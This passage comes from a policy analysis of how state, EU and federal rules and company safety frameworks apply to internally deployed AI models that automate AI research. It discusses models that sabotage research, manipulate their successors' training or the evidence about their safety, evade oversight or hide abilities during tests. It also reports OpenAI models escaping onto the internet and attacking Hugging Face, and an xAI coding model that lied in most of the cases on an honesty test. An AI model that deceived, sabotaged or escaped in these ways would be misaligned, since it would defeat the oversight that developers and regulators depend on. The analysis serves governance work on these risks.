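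Article 2(6) permanently exempts systems and models that a developer builds and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The Act doesn't define scientific research, though Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo compares this with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which draws a similar line using scale and purpose. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, whereas product research can extend to a pilot plant or full production. By analogy, the exemption would cover "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour, and small models built for studying how neural networks work. It would not cover research on using chips more efficiently or improving the reinforcement learning behind a commercial product.

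The analogy is useful but has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and the EU's data protection law describes scientific research without mentioning scale. Purpose is also hard to determine when a general discovery about learning may be used in the next commercial model. These difficulties matter less for frontier models than they might seem to, because the word "sole" already excludes most of these models. A general-purpose model that writes training code for a commercial successor, and perhaps also helps the company's lawyers, doesn't have scientific research as its only purpose.

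The Act's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will meet their duties on general-purpose models, is much clearer about development. Signatories must assess systemic risks along the model's whole life and may continue developing it only if they judge those risks acceptable. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. But it applies only to models within the Act's scope. Its duties can cover the training of a model that the developer later sells, but whether they cover a model that never leaves the company depends on the disputed reading of Recital 97.

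### The proposed federal law

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, with tests for scheming and loss of control. According to Kwon and Casper, it defines a covered developer broadly, as anyone who develops an advanced AI system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". Covered developers would have to give the department their code, training data and model weights on request, even if they had released nothing. The bill would arguably cover a model that a company uses to automate its own research, though the company could dispute whether this is use in commerce.

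The bill defines deployment narrowly, as releasing a system or giving access to it outside the developer's custody, and it prohibits deployment by developers that don't comply. This gives the department strong leverage over a company with a product to sell, but none over a model that is kept internal. The bill's power to demand information is the strongest of the four regimes, but the department would have to know that an unreleased model existed before it could ask for it, and would probably depend on a whistleblower to find out.

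### Why coverage on paper may not be enough

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps that recur across these laws. One of them, unclear scope, underlies the disputes over "extensively" and Recital 97. They argue that it persists because a system that speeds up work on its successor is both a research project and a working tool, but the law has to treat it as one or the other. If the law defines research too broadly, companies will describe ordinary operations as research, but too narrow a definition will burden harmless experiments.

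The laws also tend to rely on assessments at fixed points, although internal models change constantly. Customers want a product that behaves the same from week to week, but a company has no such reason to keep an internal model stable. It can train the model on its own code, connect it to other models or split it into several versions for different teams. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March it may have quite different abilities, although no single change was large enough to require disclosure. In both states, the company itself decides what counts as a substantial modification.

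The EU code handles this better because it ties reassessment to events such as access to new tools or an increase in the computation used to run the model. A company therefore can't wait for the next scheduled review. But signatories need to act only when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the case for the model's safety has been materially undermined, and they make that judgement themselves.

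The third gap is missing information, which makes the other two harder to close. An agency normally establishes that a company is covered before demanding its records, but with an internal model, the facts that would establish coverage are in those records. New York's registry partly solves this by identifying companies. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power and medicines, where the US government has inspectors on site or receives trial protocols before anything reaches the public.

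They add that EU officials would mainly see a high-level framework for internal models, because the code requires a detailed report only when a provider places a model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their view that internal use usually counts as placing a model on the market under the Act, which would mean that internal models usually require the detailed report too.

To make the scope clearer, Kwon and Casper suggest triggers based on what a system does. A duty could start when a company relies on the system for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. These criteria track the risk well, but a regulator would have to rely on the company's own account for most of them. A threshold for the total computation spent running the model would be easier to verify but crude. Thousands of agents fixing minor bugs could exceed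 it, while one agent that discovered a much better training method might stay far below it. A legislature could use both, with the computation threshold serving to cover companies that play down what their models do.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these definitions by regulating the company. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The law would then apply to all the company's risky activities, including training, storage and internal use.

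Ball and Ramakrishnan draw their precedent from finance because they think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. Drug regulators approve individual products, which makes sense because a manufacturer normally can't make a pill more dangerous after shipping it. A financial product can suddenly become dangerous if the bank's procedures fail, so much financial regulation applies to the bank itself. The comparison with banks is particularly apt for internal use, where the danger depends on what the company connects the model to and who monitors it.

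This approach would cover a laboratory with no revenue if it spent enough, which the California and New York tests can't guarantee. Nobody would have to decide whether a heavily modified model is a new one, because the company would disclose at regular intervals any major new capabilities it had found in the models it was training, storing or deploying. Between those disclosures, it would also report major decisions likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk.

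The law could also address dangers that no single model creates. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a company with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own assessment, but the two together could be dangerous. Other examples are a swarm of small models that each fall below a computation threshold, and the theft of an algorithmic secret that would let a rival build powerful models.

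Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if dangerous abilities triggered the law, a company could stay outside it by not looking for them. A spending trigger may seem less direct, but it creates no such incentive, because the company is already covered when it starts testing.

The most obvious objection is that a developer could stay below the $1 billion threshold by dividing its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be easy to notice. Their reply is convincing for today's large developers.

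They are more worried about dangerous abilities spreading to companies well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer. Automated research could make this worse by sharply reducing the cost of building a powerful model. A company could then do dangerous work on far less than $1 billion a year, and the spending threshold would go out of date for much the same reason as a computation threshold, though probably more slowly.

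A company-based trigger also doesn't establish what the company must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave that open, with possibilities ranging from simple disclosure to supervision as intensive as that of nuclear plants. Under such a trigger, officials would know which companies to watch, but they would still depend on those companies for information about models that nobody else has seen.

The California and New York laws use computation and revenue to decide which developers to cover, and then impose some duties on the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing before the governors signed either law, thought a mixed design of this kind could be a sensible intermediate step. Allowing a company to meet the revenue test through either revenue or research spending would be a small change, and it would close the gap for developers that sell nothing.

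### One model from January to July

Suppose a company starts training its first frontier model on January 4, 2027, and the run passes 10^26 operations on January 20. On February 1, the company gives the model to its researchers, some in New York and some in the EU. They use it to build a successor until July 31, when the company retires the model without having sold it. In 2026 the company had revenue of more than $500 million and spent more than $1 billion on AI research.

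| Law or proposal | During training | During internal use | What never begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 4: duty to publish and follow a safety framework. January 20: duty to report critical incidents involving the model | February 1: framework's rules on internal risk apply to the model's use, and summaries of any assessments become due on a regular schedule | Public transparency report |
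| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure statement due before January 4. Other duties as in California | As in California | Public transparency report |
| EU AI Act | Probably none while Article 2(8) applies | February 1, if Recital 97 covers the model: duties on systemic risk. No date if the exception for internal processes applies | On the narrow reading, all the duties on general-purpose models |
| Federal bill, if enacted as introduced | Arguably January 4: duty to provide materials on request | The same duty continues | Ban on deployment by developers that don't comply |
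| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | Company already covered on January 1 because of its 2026 spending | Coverage continues | Nothing depends on release |

The January 20 date comes from the wording of the laws. In both states, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Under a literal reading, an incident on January 15 would not involve a frontier model, even if the model had already learned to act on its own. A court or regulator might well reject that reading, but the legislatures could remove the doubt by covering models still in training.

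Other dates depend on the company's choices. If it kept the model from its European staff until April, the EU duties could start in April. If it shared neither the model nor its output with anyone in the EU, those duties might never start. The rule about "extensive" internal use has no certain start date, because a few researchers might try the model in February and the whole company might depend on it by June, without any single decision that marks the change.

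The state laws may not treat the successor as a frontier model. If the researchers make it by continuing to train the January model, the laws count the original computation as well, so the successor is a frontier model from the start. But they could instead train a better model from scratch with only 4 × 10^25 operations, using a more efficient design that the January model helped to find, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example. That model would be below the threshold in both states. The company would remain a large frontier developer, but the rules on internal use apply only to its frontier models. It could therefore use the more capable successor for research with fewer legal duties than it had for the January model.

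## Company safety frameworks and their limits on automated research

A developer's own safety framework can still cover a successor that is too efficient to count as a frontier model under state law. The framework is a published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Its thresholds depend on what a model can do, not on how much computation the training took. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy. The research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that California, New York and the EU later built on these documents when they wrote their own rules.

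OpenAI's response to its Astra model in August 2026 shows how a framework works. The company had named cyberattacks as one of the dangers it would track and had set two capability thresholds for them, High and Critical. Based on test results and experts' assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI therefore needed stronger safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and senior management decides whether they are good enough for work to continue.

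Frameworks treat automated AI R&D the same way, but the thresholds are harder to define because no single event shows that a model has crossed one, as a successful break-in might for cyberattacks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI described it as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

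### Thresholds for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. The threshold applies in principle to fields such as energy and weapons development, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, defined as twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

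Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, so "effective" computation grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold would be an 81-fold gain in a single year, not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity might not reach it, because doubling research inputs doesn't necessarily double progress.

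In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold does not cover AI that merely keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut growth in effective computation from ninefold to threefold a year, but AI agents kept it at ninefold. The agents would have doubled the rate of progress, since 3² = 9, but progress would be no faster than before the shortage, so the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. This makes sense as a definition of a runaway loop, but it also means that AI could take over most of a company's research without meeting the threshold, provided that progress stayed at its usual pace. Epoch AI found that the best models have improved at a constant rate since September 2024, which does not rule out that something like this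 is already happening.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two thresholds for research, which it calls critical capability levels. A model reaches the acceleration level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has substantially accelerated from historical rates as a result. It reaches the automation level when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team. The framework also doesn't define how much acceleration is substantial or which years count as historical. If fast progress lasted long enough, it could become part of the historical rate that Google uses for comparison. Anthropic avoids this problem by using a baseline from before AI contributed much to research.

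Another weakness of the acceleration level is that Google can confirm a model has reached it only after the acceleration has happened. The company therefore sets "alert thresholds" slightly lower, so that it knows when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its High threshold for self-improvement at a model that has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. The Critical threshold is full automation of AI research. OpenAI would consider this threshold reached if an agent outperformed human research scientists, or if, for several months, its models kept improving by as much as they did from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time that would have taken in 2024.

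The three companies could therefore classify the same situation differently, as these hypothetical cases show.

| Situation inside the company | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the rate of progress, and further acceleration looks likely | Threshold met | Acceleration level probably reached, depending on what counts as "substantially" | Too slow for the Critical speed test, which needs a fivefold speedup |
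| AI could replace the whole research staff at four times the cost | Threshold met | Automation level probably not reached, because the cost is too high | Probably Critical, since the definition has no cost limit |
| AI keeps progress at its old rate when it would otherwise have halved | Threshold not met | Acceleration level not reached | Speed test for Critical not met, but the model could be High |

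### Thresholds for autonomy

A model can be dangerous to leave unsupervised long before it can run a research programme, and the frameworks differ even more on this risk. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned systems "in high-stakes settings". It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act independently and deceptively enough that they could plausibly commit sabotage with irreversible consequences. In its policy, Anthropic identifies AI companies as the most likely near-term setting, because a model there could manipulate how its successors are trained or the evidence about their safety. Because the threshold depends partly on the permissions a company gives its model, it matches the risks of internal use better than a threshold based on ability alone.

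Google DeepMind instead looks for stealth and situational awareness, which are a model's abilities to get around basic oversight and to find out relevant facts about where it is running. A model reaches this level if Google can't rule out that, without further safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control. The level is one of the "tracked" levels that Google introduced in April for harm that would be significant but not severe. For models that reach it, Google commits to assess the remaining risk periodically, including from internal use, and to add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning if it finds that risk unacceptable.

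OpenAI tracks self-improvement but treats other autonomy risks differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that the company lists autonomous replication, hiding abilities during tests and bypassing safety mechanisms as "research categories" because the risks or the methods for measuring them are not well enough understood. These categories lack the established safeguards that tracked categories have. OpenAI's cyber thresholds might still apply to a model that breaks out of its container, but they measure how well it can hack, not how likely it is to hack without instructions.

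### When the tests run

Google DeepMind's framework requires a full assessment of a new frontier model before its first external release. The company also checks later versions after each post-training run to see whether their abilities have grown enough to need another full assessment. The framework allows testing at any point in development, "as appropriate", but sets no date for it before internal use begins.

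Google restricts what it calls high-risk internal deployment, and gives automating AI research as an example. If a model has reached one of the two critical levels for research, Google can't use it for such work until someone with the authority has accepted the remaining risk. That decision has to draw on a safety case, a written argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. But Google may not assess whether a model has reached a critical level until it prepares to release the model, after months of using it for internal research. Google could notice earlier from the speed of its own research, which the framework allows as evidence.

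Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated R&D significantly exceed those it has already reported on. At a minimum, this includes every internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that conclusion, but the policy sets no deadline for reaching it. Anthropic also does some checking before internal deployment, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on that review process.

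The Preparedness Framework covers models OpenAI plans to release and significant agents that only its staff use. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the higher threshold, Critical, also needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. Requiring safeguards during development only at the higher threshold makes sense for cyberattacks, which become much more likely once outsiders have the model. It makes less sense for self-improvement, because a model that gives every researcher a skilled assistant has its effect inside the company, before any release.

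### What crossing a threshold requires

OpenAI's 2025 text has the strictest rule on stopping development. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be adequate at that level. Google's framework lets development continue but requires strong security for the model's weights. However, Google may decide that its existing security is enough, for example because it matches what other companies use for similar models.

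Anthropic's threshold leads to several projects. The company plans to keep records of all critical activity in AI development and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from its published principles, which it calls having "eyes on everything". It will also examine its models' tendencies, partly by studying their internal workings, and fund ambitious security research. It promises that at least one disinterested outside expert will review what it publishes about this work.

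These measures vary in how much they would do about automated research. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed one of them on October 6, almost three months early. It is a method of finding weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards, intended to outperform the outsiders the company pays to look for them. But the goal concerned the filters that stop customers from getting help with chemical and biological weapons, so it has little to do with an agent editing training code inside the company. The records of development activity are much more relevant, because they might reveal that agent's mistakes or sabotage.

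The policy also sets out standards that Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should meet at the same threshold, and these are far more demanding than its own plans. A developer should be able to make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state couldn't cause catastrophic harm by stealing the weights, and that no employee, including the chief executive, could cause such harm by misusing its models. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, while assuming that the models may have manipulated some of the evidence. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic had earlier promised to pause when its safeguards were inadequate, but it replaced that promise with this reasoning.

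The remaining promises are conditional. If Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development as needed until it can make the strong argument. It makes a similar promise if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such arguments. Similarly, Google recommends the fourth of the security levels defined by RAND, a US research institute, for fully automated research, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it. Making safeguards depend on competitors is reasonable, but it means these frameworks are weakest when several companies are close together at the frontier, which is when the pressure to automate research is greatest.

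All three companies leave the decision to go ahead mainly to insiders. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve each Risk Report and any resulting plans. They then share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that elects most of the board. The board and the trust must also approve only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky. Google's framework refers to an "appropriate governance function" without saying who belongs to it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, welcomes the new tracked levels but calls the governance section thin and says the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

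### Anthropic's threshold in November 2026

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. However, after seeing extensive non-public data, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points to the company's amended prospectus, which bases the decision on how fast Anthropic is progressing overall and how capable it expects later models to be, not on its observations of current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a technical document dated the day before, states that Anthropic does not think that model has met the threshold, though the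 company is uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research.

Anthropic must get a full external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that outsiders would need to assess the risk. It defines a model as highly capable if it concludes that the model crosses the research threshold. If the company as a whole has crossed the threshold but no existing model has, this duty may not yet apply. Anthropic already submits its reports to outside reviewers such as METR, so the gap may make little difference for now. Its promise to delay if it is clearly in the lead is broader, because it includes highly capable models that Anthropic is about to develop.

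The episode also shows the value of a threshold that applies once a company expects acceleration. Google's acceleration level requires that a model "has been used" to speed up progress, so a company in Anthropic's position could say it had not yet reached that level. Anthropic's wording gave it a reason to act before the acceleration showed up in a finished model.

### The argument for tailoring

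All three companies measure automation against their own staff, which is the best argument for letting each write its own framework. How much a model speeds up research depends on the company's code, computing clusters and how its teams work, and Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from models built into these workflows, not from a model alone. A standard test given to every company's model would miss much of this. For most dangers, Google has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its testers to bring out a model's harmful abilities. But it does not expect anyone to try significantly harder than Google itself to use its models for machine learning research, so it can treat its own progress as evidence of what the models can do.

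A company can also correct its framework quickly. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The first described the threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could refer to either progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified it in just over five weeks. By contrast, California's legislature would have to pass any change to the definitions in SB 53.

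Tests need to be revised even more often than definitions. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, after finding that the shorter deadline made teams repeat their tests instead of improving them. A statute that fixed either the tests or the interval would probably have delayed these changes.

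A disadvantage of company frameworks is that a company can move a threshold as it gets close to it. In early February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that its models had reached an earlier threshold, the ability to automate entry-level research, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would have liked. Two weeks later, it replaced the entire policy. Some change was reasonable, since a threshold that nobody can measure isn't much use, and Anthropic still declared in November that it had met the threshold under the new definition. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a new definition is better or just more convenient for the company, and they had no say in any of these revisions.

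The company also interprets its own thresholds. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...* (2026) describes a dispute that followed the Hugging Face break-in in July. OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued that if escaping onto the internet and attacking another company did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Critical could also mean that a model must find a more severe kind of vulnerability, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system. Either reading might be right, but only OpenAI could decide which to apply.

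It is hard to establish what each company has promised because the commitments are spread across several documents. OpenAI now has a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet Californian and European law, while its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements. Anthropic also covers legal requirements in separate documents where they differ from its policy. Anyone comparing the two companies therefore has to read at least four documents, and the more ambitious commitments may be in the ones that were not written to satisfy a law.

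Anthropic accepts much of this criticism. It concedes in its policy that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and concludes that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are adequate. Companies can still share a standard when their tests differ. Anthropic and Google, for example, already refer to the same RAND security levels, although they protect their model weights in different ways. A common definition of accelerated research could work similarly, with each company choosing how to measure its own progress.

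### The White House Accord

The administration took a different approach to common standards. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the name that Trump now prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that the two-page document asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

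1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls are working as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
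4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement, receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering this.

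In some respects the accord goes further than the companies' own frameworks. Its controls begin during training, earlier than Google's fixed assessment before release. It calls for an outside auditor to judge whether the controls work. Anthropic's policy provides for a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether the company followed its procedures, not of whether the results were good. Google's framework says only that the company may involve outsiders where appropriate. The accord also gives the board committee direct access to the auditors' findings, whereas Anthropic's board normally receives a Risk Report after the chief executive has approved it. Two months after signing, Anthropic had not issued a new version of its policy.

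The four layers, as Mascellino describes them, do not set a threshold for any capability or mention automated AI R&D. A company could decide for itself whether monitoring "capabilities" includes the speed of its own research. The accord does not specify whether "deployment" includes internal use, who chooses the external auditor, what the auditor may see, or whether the public will learn the results. It also does not say what happens if the board committee finds a problem that the company can't fix, whereas OpenAI's framework at least specifies a halt for models that reach Critical.

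The accord therefore standardises who audits the companies but lets each company choose the criteria. Suppose that auditors visit Anthropic and Google, and that AI has made both companies' research 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic's auditor would compare this with the policy's definition and confirm that the speed had not doubled. Google's auditor would have to ask the company whether a 50% increase was "substantial". Both auditors might report that the controls were working as intended, even though one company might have tightened its security and prepared a safety case while the other had done neither. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and a shared measure of research speed would be a useful first standard.

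## How well companies have kept their commitments

Shared definitions would achieve little if companies didn't act on them, and companies' record so far is mixed. They have occasionally broken a promise outright. More often, they have interpreted a promise more narrowly than readers did, or withdrawn it. Under California's SB 53, a developer can break the law by violating its published framework, but it remains free to rewrite the framework.

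### xAI's honesty threshold

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American developers promised world leaders that they would set risk thresholds and keep to them. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework that was largely placeholders. It published a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, describes what the company did next.

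The August framework barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher mentions no such exception in the framework, and without one the release clearly breached it. The explanation is also weak because a deceptive agent that can edit code may do more damage than a deceptive chatbot. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just within the limit.

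### OpenAI's reading of its own framework

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the rating activated "the associated safeguards". Under the company's Preparedness Framework, these include protections against a model that behaves deceptively while staff use it heavily for research.

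Much later in the same document, OpenAI says that it had monitored the models its staff used for five months, but only asynchronously, so the monitor might detect sabotage but could not stop it. OpenAI concedes that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment, but says that no such report was necessary. It calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and says it had meant to require these safeguards only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had no evidence that the model had this autonomy, but it also had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes such as a benchmark of command-line tasks.

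The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the test results (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, had read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

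OpenAI's distinction makes sense in principle, because a model that can hack but soon loses track of its plan is less likely to sabotage a research programme. But the company announced this reading in the document that accompanied the launch, when the stricter reading would have been inconvenient. It was also inconsistent about uncertainty. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but treated the lack of evidence for autonomy as a reason to do without safeguards. There was some evidence, however. According to the system card, CAISI saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after "tens of hours of analysis". This differs from operating unsupervised inside a company, but without a reliable test OpenAI had little basis for dismissing it.

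The argument about autonomy became harder to defend in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face after reportedly operating independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI didn't answer when Fortune asked whether the models had reached the Critical level, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. It did act on the Critical threshold in August, when it restricted its Astra model.

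### Google and the missing test results

It is less clear whether Google kept its commitment. In its framework, Google promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

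When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had also done further evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

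The inference is plausible, though extra reasoning time can also raise scores a great deal. Google may have kept its promise if it did the further tests before launch, but nobody outside the company can tell, because it did not publish them when asked.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Its central commitment, quoted by PC Gamer, was that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced this commitment with recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

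Besides its objection to pausing alone, Anthropic gave other reasons when it announced the new policy. One was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available by the time it finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but evidence this unclear persuaded few people. It also thought that no company could build some of the strictest safeguards alone. It could have defined them to be easy to meet, but said this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

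According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that they had those capabilities could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. An Anthropic board member quoted by Semafor preferred that the company respond flexibly rather than tie itself "to the mast".

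Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer gave weight to such promises from any AI company. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought Anthropic's policy had been misdirected from the start because it focused on future catastrophes and neglected the harm chatbots already do.

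Anthropic's promise to pause is better described as withdrawn than broken, because there is no public evidence that the company crossed a threshold, lacked the required safeguards and carried on anyway. But a promise to pause is only valuable when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic dropped this one just as it was struggling to rule out that its models had reached an important research threshold.

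Karnofsky's point counts in Anthropic's favour. Staff have less reason to avoid declaring a model dangerous if doing so no longer stops the business, and in November Anthropic did announce that it had met its threshold for automated research. But such an announcement now has milder consequences.

The withdrawal probably didn't break SB 53 either. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher says the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Keeping the two documents separate makes Anthropic's most detailed promises the easiest to withdraw. Anthropic says it separated them because it wants its main policy to focus on the gravest risks and not on every legal obligation.

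### What the scores measure

In 2023, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, their earliest large set of promises to the US government. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a rubric and public information to score the companies. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each with at least 60%.

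A company could score low because it did little or because it published little. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done, and much of the commitments' wording was so vague that the researchers had to decide what would count as compliance. The percentages are therefore better evidence of how much each company disclosed than of how many commitments it kept.

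The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas. Five of the nine companies also completed its survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using absolute standards, and the institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

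| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
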